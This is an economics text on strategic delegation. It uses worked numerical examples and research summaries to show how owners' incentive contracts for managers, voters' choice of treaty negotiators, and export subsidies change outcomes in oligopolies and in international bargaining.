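| | Owner 2 pays on profit (α = 1) | Owner 2 adds weight on sales (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 pays on profit (α = 1)** | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| **Owner 1 adds weight on sales (α = 0.4)** | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

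This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better with one choice whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both make that choice than if neither does. Putting weight on sales in the manager's pay raises an owner's earnings from 25 to 28 if the rival pays on profit alone, and from 16 to 18 if the rival also puts weight on sales. Both owners therefore do it, and each earns 7 less than if neither had.

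The table allows only two contracts, but 0.4 is also the equilibrium when the owners can choose any α. Solving both managers' best replies together gives

q₁ = (20 − 10α₁ + 5α₂) / 3

p = (20 + 5α₁ + 5α₂) / 3

Owner 1 chooses α₁ to maximise (p − 5)q₁, and the best choice is

α₁ = 0.5 − α₂ / 4

If both owners follow this rule, they can only settle at 0.4. When one owner makes its manager more aggressive, the other's best contract becomes slightly milder, so the race stops before all profit is gone. Starting from a rival who pays on profit, the owners' successive best replies are 0.25, 0.44 and 0.39, and they soon converge on 0.4.

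Customers gain more than the owners lose. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by 22, from 50 to 72, while the owners together lose 14. The net gain of 8 arises because the extra units, which neither firm would make if both managers maximised profit, are worth more to buyers than they cost to make. Sklivas likewise finds that delegation brings firms that compete on quantity closer to perfect competition.

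Unlike the principal in the four-outcome game, an owner who delegates alone gains at the other owner's expense, earning 3 more while the other earns 9 less. The other owner can recover some of that loss by delegating too.

The same race can start wherever two principals can each appoint a delegate that the other side can see, and aggressive action by either delegate hurts the other side and makes its delegate hold back. Fershtman and Judd point to James Brander and Barbara Spencer's work on trade policy, in which governments subsidise their exporters to make foreign competitors cut back. The subsidy lowers an exporter's costs, much as a low α makes a manager act as if costs were lower. Fershtman and Judd also suggest that a sales manager might overpay salespeople for extra sales if this leads competing salespeople to work less. When firms compete on price, the incentives are reversed.

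### What strengthens or weakens the distortion

The equilibrium α depends on how profitable the market is. For two firms with the same unit cost c, and a price equal to a minus total output, it is

α = 1 − (a − c) / (5c)

α falls as the unit cost falls. In the example, it turns negative once the unit cost drops below about 3.33, so the owner would penalise the manager for profit and reward revenue even more.

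When costs differ, delegation increases the lower-cost firm's market share. Suppose firm 1's unit cost is 4 and firm 2's is 6. With profit-maximising managers, they produce 6 and 4 units. In the delegation equilibrium, owner 1 sets α at zero, so its manager pursues revenue alone, while owner 2 sets it at about 0.67. Firm 1's output rises to 8 and firm 2's stays at 4, which raises firm 1's market share from 60 to 67 per cent. Owner 1's profit falls from 36 to 32 and owner 2's from 16 to 8. Customers benefit because total output rises and more of it comes from the lower-cost firm.

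If the cost gap is wide enough, the owner of the lower-cost firm gains when both owners delegate. With unit costs of 4 and 8, delegation raises owner 1's profit from about 44.4 to 46.1 and cuts owner 2's from 7.1 to 1.3. Fershtman and Judd say only that both owners surely lose when their costs are identical. Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021), in *Our product is unique*, find a similar exception when products differ in quality. In their model, owners hire managers who believe the two products are less interchangeable than they are. If the products are in fact close substitutes and one is sufficiently better, the owner of the better one gains even though both owners delegate.

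Uncertainty about costs weakens the distortion. The owner must choose one α before knowing the unit cost, and any α below 1 leads the manager to ignore a larger amount of that cost when it is high. At α = 0.4, the manager ignores 1.8 of a unit cost of 3 but 4.2 of a unit cost of 7, when extra output is least worthwhile. If each firm's unit cost in the example is equally likely to be 3 or 7, independently of the other's, the equilibrium α rises from 0.4 to about 0.52.

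It rises slightly less, to 0.51, if the two firms always have the same cost. The firm's manager is then most aggressive when the rival's costs are high too, so the firm still sells enough to benefit from the rival's retreat. (Fershtman and Judd's theorem is worded as if shared costs had the opposite effect, but their formula and abstract agree with this account.) In this example, uncertainty about costs matters far more than whether the firms share it. Uncertainty about demand makes less difference. An owner who is unsure how steeply the price falls as output rises chooses the same α as before, and one who is unsure of a uses its average.

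The number of firms matters as well. Fershtman and Judd prove that managers become profit-maximisers as the number grows without limit. With n identical firms and known costs, the model gives

α = 1 − (n − 1)(a − c) / [(n² + 1)c]

In the example, α is 1 for a monopolist, 0.4 for two or three firms, 0.54 for five, 0.73 for ten and 0.97 for a hundred. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and in a crowded market each owner gains too little from the other firms' retreat to justify the cost of overproducing. Owners therefore distort incentives most when there are only a few firms, and the distortion is already smaller with five firms than with three.

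Scrimitore extends the analysis to markets in which some firms have managers paid to sell more and others simply maximise profit. The firms with these managers always earn more than the others, but each additional manager of this kind lowers profits for both groups. Total welfare still keeps rising until every firm has one.

### If owners could simply fix output

Fershtman and Judd identify a difficulty with their own result. Suppose there is no uncertainty and an owner can write a contract that forces the manager to make exactly 5 units. The rival owner cannot get that manager to produce less by making its own manager more aggressive, so the rival's best reply is also to make 5 units. Both owners then earn 25, and the ordinary outcome is an equilibrium.

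The outcome in which each owner earns 18 is still an equilibrium. If owner 2 sets α = 0.4, owner 1 can do no better than to have its manager make 6 units, either by setting α = 0.4 or by ordering that quantity. But owners who could choose between the two equilibria would presumably choose the one in which each earns 25. Fershtman and Judd accept that their result loses much of its appeal without uncertainty.

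They answer that real owners don't know enough to fix output in advance. Suppose a is equally likely to be 14 or 26, and only the managers find out which before production. If both contracts require 5 units, each owner earns 55 when a is 26 and loses 5 when a is 14, an average of 25. If one owner instead lets its manager maximise profit while the rival still produces 5, its firm sells 8 units when a is 26 and 2 when a is 14. That owner earns 64 or 4, an average of 34, so the fixed-output contracts are no longer an equilibrium. But once managers have discretion, they respond to each other's incentives, and each owner again has a reason to distort its own manager's incentives.

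This defence seems sound, but it only rules out a rigid order. Fershtman and Judd also restrict owners to contracts that are linear in profit and sales. They call this restriction and the lack of a detailed account of what managers know and owners don't the major weakness of their analysis. They cite work by Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which linear contracts are optimal in some realistic settings, and a later paper of their own in which the basic insight still holds when managers may shirk.

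The size of the loss depends on the type of contract. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, Miller and Pazgal (2001) let owners tie a manager's pay to the rival firm's profit instead of to sales. Owners whose firms compete on quantity still make their managers more aggressive, by rewarding them when the rival earns less. In the example's equilibrium with these contracts, each manager gains a third of whatever the rival loses. Each firm makes about 5.6 units and each owner earns about 21, against 18 with the sales contracts. The owners lose less because a manager rewarded for the rival's losses cuts output by only a third of a unit, not half, for each unit the rival adds, so the other owner gains less from overproducing.

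The prediction also depends on managers cutting output when a rival's manager is paid to sell more. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, ran a laboratory version of the quantity game in which owners could pay managers on profit alone or add a sales bonus. Owners rarely chose the bonus, although theory predicts that they would. Huck and colleagues consider this rational, because managers with unequal contracts did not behave as the theory predicts. In the example, if the rival's manager kept making 5 units, an owner who set α = 0.4 would earn 22.75 instead of the expected 28, which is less than the 25 she would earn by paying on profit alone.

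Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, report that an experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues gave the theory more support, because owners did induce aggressive behaviour by making their managers' pay fall as competitors' profits rose. The evidence is therefore mixed. The first experiment suggests that owners may avoid the dilemma because they doubt that anyone will give way.

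### What could stop the race

A ban on sales incentives would have to bind both owners and cover more than the written contract. Fershtman and Judd note that an owner can get the same effect by hiring someone already inclined to behave aggressively, and cite work showing that owners can also influence competitors by changing how they finance the firm. A regulator would find either hard to prohibit and would have little reason to try, since in the example a successful ban would leave customers 22 worse off and the owners 14 better off.

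The owners could instead agree not to use such contracts, but each would gain by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. Lambertini and Trombetta (1998), in *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude*, work out when such an agreement would hold if the firms meet repeatedly and a single breach ends cooperation for good. In the example, an owner who breaks the agreement gains about 3.1 once and then loses 7 in every later period, so the agreement holds if each owner values next period's profit at least 31 per cent as much as today's. Each must also be able to see what the other has offered its manager, or nobody would notice a breach.

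Owners who can make such agreements might go further and agree on contracts that penalise sales. With α at 1.75, each manager would act as if a unit cost 8.75. Each firm would make only 3.75 units, the price would rise to 12.5 and each owner would earn about 28.1, as much as in a perfect cartel. This agreement is harder to sustain because cheating is more tempting, and the owners must value next period's profit at least 61 per cent as much as today's. Lambertini and Trombetta find that, provided the managers do not collude, impatient owners delegate, moderately patient ones do not, and very patient ones delegate again, this time to restrict output. A competition authority would therefore have good reason to distrust owners who said they were only agreeing to end a wasteful race.

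The cost of delegating can deter the second owner from doing it, even without an agreement between the owners. If offering the sales-weighted contract cost an owner 2.5, the first to use it would still gain 0.5, but the second would lose 0.5 by following. Kaushik Basu's 1995 model, as Scrimitore describes it, has an equilibrium in which only the more efficient firm pays to hire a manager, and that firm becomes the market leader.

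Managers with bargaining power can have a similar effect. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017) assume that the owner and manager negotiate the weight on sales. The manager wants a larger weight than the owner does. Depending on the manager's bargaining power and how similar the products are, both owners may prefer profit maximisation. In the example, an owner facing a profit-maximising rival would gain nothing from the contract if bargaining lowered α to −0.5.

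Secrecy would also end the race, at least in theory. Lambertini and Trombetta cite Michael Katz's 1991 result that if rivals cannot observe the contracts, the outcome is the same as without delegates. A manager who can't see the other's contract has no reason to sell less in response to it, so paying for extra sales gains the owner nothing. But secrecy has to bind both owners, because each wants its own contract to be known. Fershtman and Judd think managers would learn each other's incentives anyway, since firms seldom change such contracts and the managers compete repeatedly.

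Corporate governance codes now often require firms to disclose managers' contracts, and Fanti and colleagues report that more than 50 countries had adopted such codes by the end of 2005. The codes are meant to protect shareholders from opportunistic managers, but in a market like this one they also make it easier for the shareholders' own firms to start the race.

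## Managers who compete on price, and what owners do in practice

The race to overproduce depends on outputs being strategic substitutes. Prices of differentiated products are usually strategic complements, so when firms compete on price, both owners can gain by distorting their managers' incentives.

### Paying managers to keep prices up

Suppose two firms sell competing brands, each unit costs 1 to make, and firm 1 sells

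q₁ = 34 − 2p₁ + p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Firm 2's demand has the same form. The owners again use the contracts from *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on sales, so a manager treats the unit cost as α. Manager 1's best reply to the other firm's price is

p₁ = (34 + 2α₁ + p₂) / 4

If both owners pay on profit alone, each firm charges 12, sells 22 units and earns 242.

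If owner 1 now sets α = 2.5, manager 1's pay depends on 2.5 times profit minus 1.5 times sales, so the manager is less eager to sell and raises the price to 12.8. If firm 2 kept charging 12, owner 1's profit would drop to about 240.7. But manager 2 has gained customers and does best to raise its own price to 12.2. Some of those customers return to firm 1, and owner 1's profit is 243.1. Owner 1's profit comes first in each cell.

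| | Owner 2 pays on profit (α = 1) | Owner 2 penalises sales (α = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 pays on profit (α = 1)** | 242, 242 | 250.9, 243.1 |
| **Owner 1 penalises sales (α = 2.5)** | 243.1, 250.9 | 252, 252 |

As in the quantity game, each owner does better with the distorted contract whatever the other does. But here both owners earn more than if neither had used it, with a price of 13 and a profit of 252 each. The equilibrium is the same when the owners can choose any α. Fershtman and Judd prove that the equilibrium α exceeds 1 in every market of this kind with linear demand.

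An owner who delegates alone gains only 1.1, while the rival gains 8.9. If the contract cost 1.2 to set up, neither owner would adopt it, although both would be much better off if both did. So although price competition removes one dilemma, it can create another in which each owner waits for the other to raise prices.

The owners' prices also stay well below what a cartel would charge. Full collusion would mean a price of 17.5 and a profit of 272.25 each, which the owners could reach if both set α at 9.25. But if one owner did that, the other could earn 294 by setting α at about 2.6.

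The owners together gain 20 at the expense of customers, whose surplus falls by 43, from 484 to 441. A regulator therefore has good reason to object to sales penalties here, but not to sales bonuses in the quantity game.

Fershtman and Judd's worry that owners might give their managers fixed orders is also less serious when managers compete on price. If owners could order their managers to charge a set price, both choosing 12 would be an equilibrium, but each owner would earn 10 less than with the incentive contracts. Fershtman and Judd conclude that their theory may be more relevant to markets with differentiated products.

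### Contracts that refer to the rival

Miller and Pazgal study relative-profit contracts, under which the manager maximises the firm's profit plus θ times the rival's profit. A positive θ makes the manager reluctant to take the rival's customers, unlike the negative θ that owners chose in the quantity game.

With the demand above, owners whose managers set prices choose θ = 1/3, and the price rises from 12 without delegation to 13.375. If the same managers chose quantities instead, the owners would choose θ = −1/5, and the price would fall from 14.2 without delegation to the same 13.375.

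| | Managers maximise profit | Relative-profit contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms set prices** | Price 12, each earns 242 | Price 13.375, each earns 255.2 |
| **Firms set quantities** | Price 14.2, each earns 261.4 | Price 13.375, each earns 255.2 |

Without special incentives, price competition is fiercer than quantity competition. A manager who expects the rival's price to stay fixed can win many customers by undercutting it. Undercutting wins fewer customers if the manager expects the rival's output to stay fixed, because the rival will then have to lower its price to sell that output. Each owner can use the manager's contract to offset this difference. Miller and Pazgal prove that the outcome is the same whether both firms set prices, both set quantities or one does each, provided that the owners have enough control over how their managers respond. Sales contracts give owners slightly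 too little control, so in the example the price is 13 when firms set prices and about 13.16 when they set quantities.

Whether delegation helps owners therefore depends largely on how high prices would be without it. When firms compete on price, prices start low and delegation raises them, which helps owners. When firms compete on quantity, prices start higher and delegation lowers them, which hurts owners.

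Market share is another measure that depends on the rival. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, analyses firms that compete on quantity and pay their managers on profit plus a reward for market share. The reward makes a manager more aggressive, as a sales bonus does, but it also makes the manager cut output less when the rival expands. In the previous section's example, the manager cuts about 0.41 of a unit for each unit the rival adds, instead of half a unit. As with relative-profit contracts, this weakens each owner's incentive to make its manager more aggressive, and each owner earns about 19.7 instead of the 18 it would earn under sales contracts. Ritz finds that an owner who can commit to one type of contract in advance will always choose market share over sales.

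A firm's organisation can change these results. Vroom (2006), in *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry*, lets firms that compete on quantity separate production from marketing. The marketing manager then buys from the production department at an internal price, and sells less if that price is above cost. Combining this separation with relative-profit pay can leave owners better off than if neither firm had used either device, as long as the production department has enough bargaining power to keep the internal price high.

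### When a pay contract resembles a cartel

Fershtman and Judd did not model rewards for a competitor's profit, partly because such rewards can obviously help firms collude and so might be illegal. Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, argue that competition authorities should pay attention to these rewards because they could let firms collude without an explicit agreement.

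Firms can also keep prices high through ordinary tacit collusion, in which any cheating would end the arrangement for good. In the example, owners who ran their firms themselves could hold the price at 13.375 this way if they valued next period's profit at least 14 per cent as much as today's. This threshold rises to 50 per cent when the two products are identical. With the contracts, even owners who care only about today's profit reach the price of 13.375, and each does so for its own benefit.

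Large companies usually have to disclose their managers' contracts, however, so a regulator can check them for positive weights on rivals' profits. Delbono and Lambertini also suggest watching for firms that leave capacity idle or dismantle it. A penalty on the firm's own sales might be harder to challenge because it does not refer to the rival, yet in the example it raises the price almost as much.

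### Owners in the laboratory

An experiment can separate the strategic motive for a sales bonus from the ordinary ones, because the experimenter can remove effort, risk and differences in talent. In the experiment by Huck and colleagues, 72 students in Berlin played owners and managers for 15 rounds, and the owners seldom offered the bonus. The price was 60 minus total output, production cost nothing, and everyone saw both contracts before the managers chose output. The managers' pay did not come out of the owners' profits, so an owner who understood the game would offer the bonus only for its effect on the other firm.

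The experiment had three versions, which differed in whether firms kept the same rival and in how often managers chose output. Owners made 180 choices in each version and offered the bonus in 17.8, 16.1 and 26.7 per cent of them. In one version, no owner offered it in the last five rounds.

In theory, when only one manager has a bonus, that manager makes 28 units and the other makes 16. When firms kept the same rival, the actual averages were 24.3 and 23.0. An owner who was the only one to offer the bonus earned 293 points, less than the predicted 450 or so and also less than the 400 that each owner should earn if neither offers it. Huck and colleagues suggest that managers in the weaker position disliked being worse off than their rivals and were willing to lose money to punish them.

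Later experiments give the theory more support. Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues (2016), in *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, ran four sessions of 36 people, each lasting 50 rounds. Owners chose both the type of contract (profit combined with revenue, or with performance relative to the rival) and the weight on each part. They rarely based pay on their own firm's profit alone, and they chose relative performance more often than revenue, as the theory predicts. The weights were less extreme than predicted, though, and output was mostly higher. Perhaps owners were more willing to distort incentives than in the experiment by Huck and colleagues, which offered only one size of bonus, because they could now do so mildly.

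Du, Ye and Heywood (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, paired a private owner who wanted profit with a public owner who wanted to maximise welfare. Both put the predicted weight on sales, but only when they played with robot managers or had practised with them. A robot can be programmed to give way when theory predicts it, so this result also suggests that owners hesitate because they do not trust people to do the same.

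Those three experiments all used quantity competition. Potters and Yang compared strategic substitutes with strategic complements in an experiment with 180 participants. The wording was neutral and did not mention firms or prices. Each principal chose a weight λ between 0 and 2, and the delegate's payoff was λ times the principal's own payoff plus (1 − λ) times the other principal's. A λ above 1 rewards the delegate for harming the other principal.

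| | Predicted λ | Average λ | Choices with λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes** | 1.4 | 1.38 | 74% |
| **Complements** | 0.6 | 1.19 | 60% |

With substitutes, principals behaved much as the theory predicts. With complements, the theory predicts that principals will tell their delegates to be less aggressive toward the other side, but more often principals told them to compete. These principals earned 44.6 on average, almost the same as the 44.4 predicted without delegation and far below the 67.2 predicted with it.

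Potters and Yang attribute this to the delegates' behaviour. With complements, delegates cooperated more than their incentives justified, so principals had little need to encourage cooperation. Given how the delegates behaved, the best λ would have been about 1.10. The principals may therefore have understood their situation, but the gain that theory predicts under price competition did not appear. Fershtman and Judd expected their theory to be most relevant to this kind of market, but it performed worse there in this study.

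### What executives are paid for

Company records show that owners use some of these contracts, but their reasons are much harder to determine. Ritz quotes General Motors' compensation committee, which tied annual bonuses for 2003 to measures that included net income and market share, and called the targets "very aggressive". Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch also took market share into account. In June 2005, General Motors' discounts to buyers averaged $7,032 per vehicle.

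Ritz describes this evidence as suggestive but selective. Boards may reward market share for strategic reasons or, more simply, because they regard it as a sign of good management, and the evidence does not distinguish between the two. It also fits the theory only if carmakers compete on quantity, an assumption Ritz defends by treating output as a choice of capacity. If they compete mainly on price, rewarding market share encourages managers to undercut rivals, and the owners would do better without the reward.

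Pay linked to rivals' profits offers a better test because the strategic theory can be compared with a well-known ordinary explanation. When industry conditions improve, every firm's profit rises, whatever its manager has done. Subtracting rivals' performance removes some of that luck, so the ordinary theory predicts that a manager's pay falls when rivals do well. The strategic theory predicts the same when firms compete on quantity, but the opposite when they compete on price.

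In *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) argue that the need to soften competition explains why executives' pay so rarely falls when rivals do well. In their model, the best contract puts a positive weight on both firms' performance, and more weight on the rival's where competition is stronger. They found that total pay rose with both the firm's own performance and its rivals'. In the 1996 version, they say that alternative theories of how competition affects executive pay do not fit their results.

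Delbono and Lambertini point out, however, that the link was positive even in industries such as chemicals and petroleum, where limits on capacity make quantity competition more likely. They take this as a sign of collusion. An owner in such an industry who acted alone would lose by rewarding the manager for the rival's profit, because the manager would cut output and the rival would expand, so strategic delegation by itself cannot explain the pattern. Boards that simply let pay rise when the whole industry does well would also produce it, so the finding does not show that owners had a strategic motive.

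Another explanation is that the same investors own the competing firms. Asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold shares in many rivals and charge a percentage of all the assets they manage, so they gain little when one of their companies takes business from another. They may therefore accept executive pay that depends only weakly on beating competitors. A manager with such a contract has the same aims as the shareholders, who also want the rival to do well. If investors in the price example valued the rival's profit a third as much as their own firm's, and managers shared that aim, the price would be 13.375 even if the contracts were secret. The contract and the price would be the same as under strategic delegation.

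Strategic delegation works only if rivals can see the contract, whereas filtering out luck or pleasing a common owner works even if the contract is secret, so disclosure can help distinguish the two explanations. A 2018 study by Bloomfield, which Potters and Yang summarise, found that in industries with quantity competition, pay based on revenue was more common where a few firms dominated, but only after a rule required companies to disclose executive pay. The pattern did not appear in industries with price competition. This is the strongest evidence from actual pay that owners act strategically, because a non-strategic motive would produce the same result only if it depended on disclosure, concentration and the type of competition all at once.

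This evidence is not conclusive, because researchers have to infer how firms compete, and pay may itself change how they compete. A 2006 study by Kedia, which Potters and Yang also describe, has the same difficulty. It found that pay depended more on sales and less on profit in industries where firms' choices were substitutes than where they were complements. Neither study shows owners paying managers to keep prices high. Bloomfield had no reliable data to test for this, so the case in which delegation helps both owners still has the least evidence.

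## Voters and governments that send a negotiator unlike themselves

An owner can change a manager's aims by changing the manager's pay. Voters can rarely do this with a politician on a fixed salary, but they can elect someone whose aims already differ from their own. If the politician will negotiate a treaty, voters may do best to choose someone who values it less than they do. A negotiator with little to gain from an agreement can easily reject it, so the other side has to offer better terms.

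Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, models strategic delegation with two nations that each appoint a citizen to bargain over something that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. The principal can be a decisive voter choosing a president, or a prime minister choosing a cabinet member. Arvaniti and Habla (2020), in *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, apply the idea to climate treaties. They assume that each side knows what the other's delegate wants, arguing that senior politicians generally have well-known agendas.

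### A climate treaty between two countries

This example puts simple numbers into Arvaniti and Habla's model to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate the effect of any real treaty. Each unit of abatement (emissions avoided) is worth 1 to voters in each of the two countries, wherever it takes place. Abating q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

Without a treaty, each country abates 1 unit, because abating more would cost it more than its own benefit. Each gains 2 from the two countries' combined abatement and pays 0.5, for a net benefit of 1.5. A further unit is worth 2 to the two countries together, so the ideal treaty has each abate 2 units, for a net benefit of 4 − 2 = 2 each.

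Now let delegates negotiate. They value each unit of abatement at θ₁ and θ₂, and a sincere delegate, who agrees with the voters, has θ = 1. If the talks fail, each delegate sets policy at home and abates θ units. If they succeed, each country abates θ₁ + θ₂ units, which is best for the two delegates jointly, and one country pays the other so that both delegates gain equally compared with failure. Economists call this the *Nash bargaining solution*. The payment to country 1 comes to ¾(θ₂² − θ₁²), so the country whose delegate cares less about abatement receives money. Country 1's voters get

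V₁ = 2(θ₁ + θ₂) − (θ₁ + θ₂)²/2 + ¾(θ₂² − θ₁²)

If country 2 sends a sincere delegate, country 1's voters do best with a delegate at θ₁ = 0.4. If the talks failed, he would abate only 0.4 units and country 2 would get 0.9. Country 2's delegate therefore accepts a treaty under which each country abates 1.4 units and country 2 pays 0.63 to country 1. Country 1 gets 2.45 and country 2 gets 1.19, which is less than country 2 would have got if nobody had negotiated and both countries had followed their voters' wishes.

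Country 2's voters have the same incentive. Country 1's best choice is θ₁ = 0.8 − 0.4θ₂, and when both countries follow this rule, each chooses θ = 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Arrangement | Abatement by each country | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, sincere delegates | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Treaty, sincere delegates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Treaty, only country 1 chooses strategically (θ₁ = 0.4) | 1.4 | 2.45 | 1.19 |
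| Treaty, both choose strategically (θ = 4/7) | 1.14 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

In equilibrium, neither country pays the other, and both have sent a negotiator who wants too little abatement. The treaty could have added 0.5 to each country's payoff but adds only 0.13, so about three quarters of the gain is lost. The voters are in the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as the owners who paid their managers to sell more. The treaty still reduces emissions, and Arvaniti and Habla prove that it always does so in their model.

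The distortion comes entirely from the prospect of negotiating. If no treaty were possible, country 1's choice of delegate would not affect how much country 2 abated, and voters would elect someone who agreed with them.

Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, reach a bleaker conclusion. In their model, when pollution is global, the elected politicians ignore the environment and the treaty achieves nothing. Buchholz and colleagues add that if governments could not negotiate, politicians could be greener, the damage smaller and the median voter, whose views lie in the middle of the electorate, better off. Arvaniti and Habla attribute the difference to the cost of abatement, since each further unit costs the same in the earlier model. They assume instead that each unit costs more than the last, which seems more realistic for emissions,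 and voters then choose delegates who still care somewhat about the climate.

### Who decides if the talks fail

Country 1's delegate gets good terms only because he would control policy if negotiations broke down. Segendorff calls this arrangement *strong delegation*. Under *weak delegation*, the delegate has to report the failure to the principals, who then set policy themselves.

In the treaty example, weak delegation removes most of the harm. Voters still choose delegates who want less abatement than they do, but the gap is smaller (θ = 0.75), and each country gets 1.875. The treaty now loses a quarter of its potential gain instead of three quarters. Neither country can end up below 1.5, because its voters could always send a sincere delegate, who would reject anything worse.

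Segendorff's numerical example shows the contrast more clearly. Each nation divides one unit of resources between a private good and the shared one, and neither nation can pay the other. With identical principals, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Each nation's contribution | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.90 | 1.340 |
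| Weak delegation | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.75 | 1.223 |

With strong delegation, the nations contribute less than they would without a treaty, and both principals end up worse off than if they had not negotiated. Segendorff acknowledges that his results depend on the utility function he chose. In the climate example, strong delegation is disappointing but no worse than having no treaty.

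Both countries would like both sides to keep control over what happens if talks fail, but neither wants to be the only one that does. In a companion essay, Segendorff lets the principals choose both their delegates and how much power to give them. The principals appoint delegates who care relatively little about the shared good and give them full power.

Requiring the legislature to ratify the treaty may help. Arvaniti and Habla cite a 2009 paper by Graziosi showing that ratification limits strategic delegation. In the example, the treaty is worth 1.19 to country 2. Its legislature would reject the treaty if voters' wishes would then prevail in both countries, since country 2 would get 1.5. If rejection instead left the two delegates in charge, country 2 would get only 0.9, so its legislature would ratify.

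Giving delegates more authority can help voters. Spycher and Winkler (2020) study voluntary treaties and find that voters can reach their best possible outcome when delegates decide on both membership and emissions. When delegates have less authority, which is called weak delegation, strategic appointments defeat any attempt to attract more members by making the treaty less ambitious.

### Unequal countries and side payments

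Suppose country 2's voters value each unit of abatement at 2 instead of 1, and the rest of the example stays the same. With sincere delegates, the treaty would raise country 1's payoff from 2.5 to 3.75 and country 2's from 4 to 5.25. But country 1's voters send someone who values a unit at 0.19, country 2's send someone who values it at 1.52, and country 2 pays 1.71. Both countries end up with 3.67, so country 2 would do better without a treaty, when it would get 4.

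Arvaniti and Habla find that when abatement costs are the same in both countries, both gain only if their voters' valuations of abatement differ by a factor of less than 4/3 or more than 10/3. Large differences help because the less concerned country then sends a delegate who puts no value on abatement. The model does not allow a delegate who puts a negative value on it, so that country cannot push for still better terms.

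Side payments make the temptation stronger. In an international carbon market, countries make these payments through the allocation of permits, because a country that receives more than it needs can sell the rest. If the two equal countries in the example could not pay each other, voters would choose delegates at θ = 0.6 and each country would get 1.68, slightly more than the 1.63 it gets with payments. This is surprising because economists usually favour permit trading, which moves abatement to wherever it is cheapest. Arvaniti and Habla conclude that for realistic combinations of costs and benefits, an agreement on caps without permit trading is more promising.

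### When voters prefer an enthusiast

Indifference helps a negotiator if the others need his consent, but if they can go ahead without him, it may only get him left out. Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, analyses a legislature in which each district sends a delegate to decide on a public project. A majority coalition forms, agrees on the terms and can tax the districts outside it up to a limit.

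Within the coalition, a district does better with a reluctant delegate. Bargaining leaves every member equally well off by his own valuation, so a delegate who values the project at 1 more also has to pay 1 more. But coalitions therefore recruit enthusiasts, who need no compensation for their support and will even compensate others. A district with a reluctant delegate is thus more likely to be left out of the coalition and pay the maximum tax.

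The voting rule determines which concern matters more. If a project needs only a small majority, the coalition has many outsiders to tax and few members to share the proceeds, so districts choose delegates keener on the project than they are. If it needs nearly everyone's consent, districts gain little from joining the coalition and choose reluctant delegates, as in a treaty negotiation. In Harstad's model, the best rule requires less than unanimity. The economist Knut Wicksell argued that unanimity is best because it stops the majority from exploiting the minority. He would be right if the districts' voters decided in person, but they respond to a unanimity rule by sending reluctant delegates, who block projects the voters would have wanted.

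Voters may also want a delegate with stronger views than their own when countries set policy separately. *The Politics of 1992* (Persson and Tabellini, 1990) models two countries between which capital can move, giving each government a reason to cut its tax on capital. Voters anticipate this and elect someone who favours higher taxes than the median voter does. This offsets part of the tax competition, though governments still tax capital less than they would if it were less mobile. Arvaniti and Habla describe a similar result from Hattori (2010) for environmental policy set without a treaty. Voters elect a less green politician when the countries' policies are strategic substitutes and a greener one when they are strategic complements.

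Unequal countries may distort their choice of government in opposite directions. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* considers two such countries that cannot make side payments. One elects a government greener than its median voter and the other elects one less green than its own, but their agreement still produces more abatement than they would achieve without cooperating.

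### Subsidising exporters

A government can also influence foreigners by changing the incentives of its own firms. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, credit the theory of strategic trade policy to two papers by James Brander and Barbara Spencer, from 1983 and 1985. In this theory, the government is the principal, its exporter is the delegate, and the outsider is a foreign competitor.

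Suppose the two firms from the quantity game belong to different countries and sell only to a third. If only one government subsidises its exporter, its best rate is 3.75 per unit. After deducting the subsidy, its country earns about 28.1 instead of 25, and the other country earns about 14.1. These are the same results as when only one owner pays the manager to sell more.

If both governments subsidise, each pays 3 per unit and each country earns only 18. Each exporter's profit, however, rises from 25 to 36, while taxpayers in each country pay 18. The firms would therefore lobby to keep the subsidies, unlike the owners in the sales race, who would all welcome an end to it.

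When firms compete on price, a government's best policy is to tax exports. In the earlier price example, each government would charge its firm 1.5 per unit, and each country's earnings, including the tax revenue, would rise from 242 to 252. But each firm's profit after the tax would fall to 220.5. Governments may therefore find it politically easier to adopt the policy that harms both countries than the one that helps them.

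### Elections, appointments and experiments

The best support for strategic voting comes from laboratory research. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) reports a game modelled on climate negotiations. Representatives made decisions for their groups, and group members could re-elect them or vote them out after each round. The groups tended to elect selfish players. This fits the theory, but members may have kept representatives who had earned them more money without thinking about how other groups would respond.

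People don't always prefer selfish leaders. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods* (Hamman, Weber and Woon, 2011), groups mostly elected generous leaders and replaced those who did not require full contributions. These leaders did not have to bargain with another group, so a reluctant one would have brought no advantage. The results of the two experiments fit the theory, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be a clean test of it.

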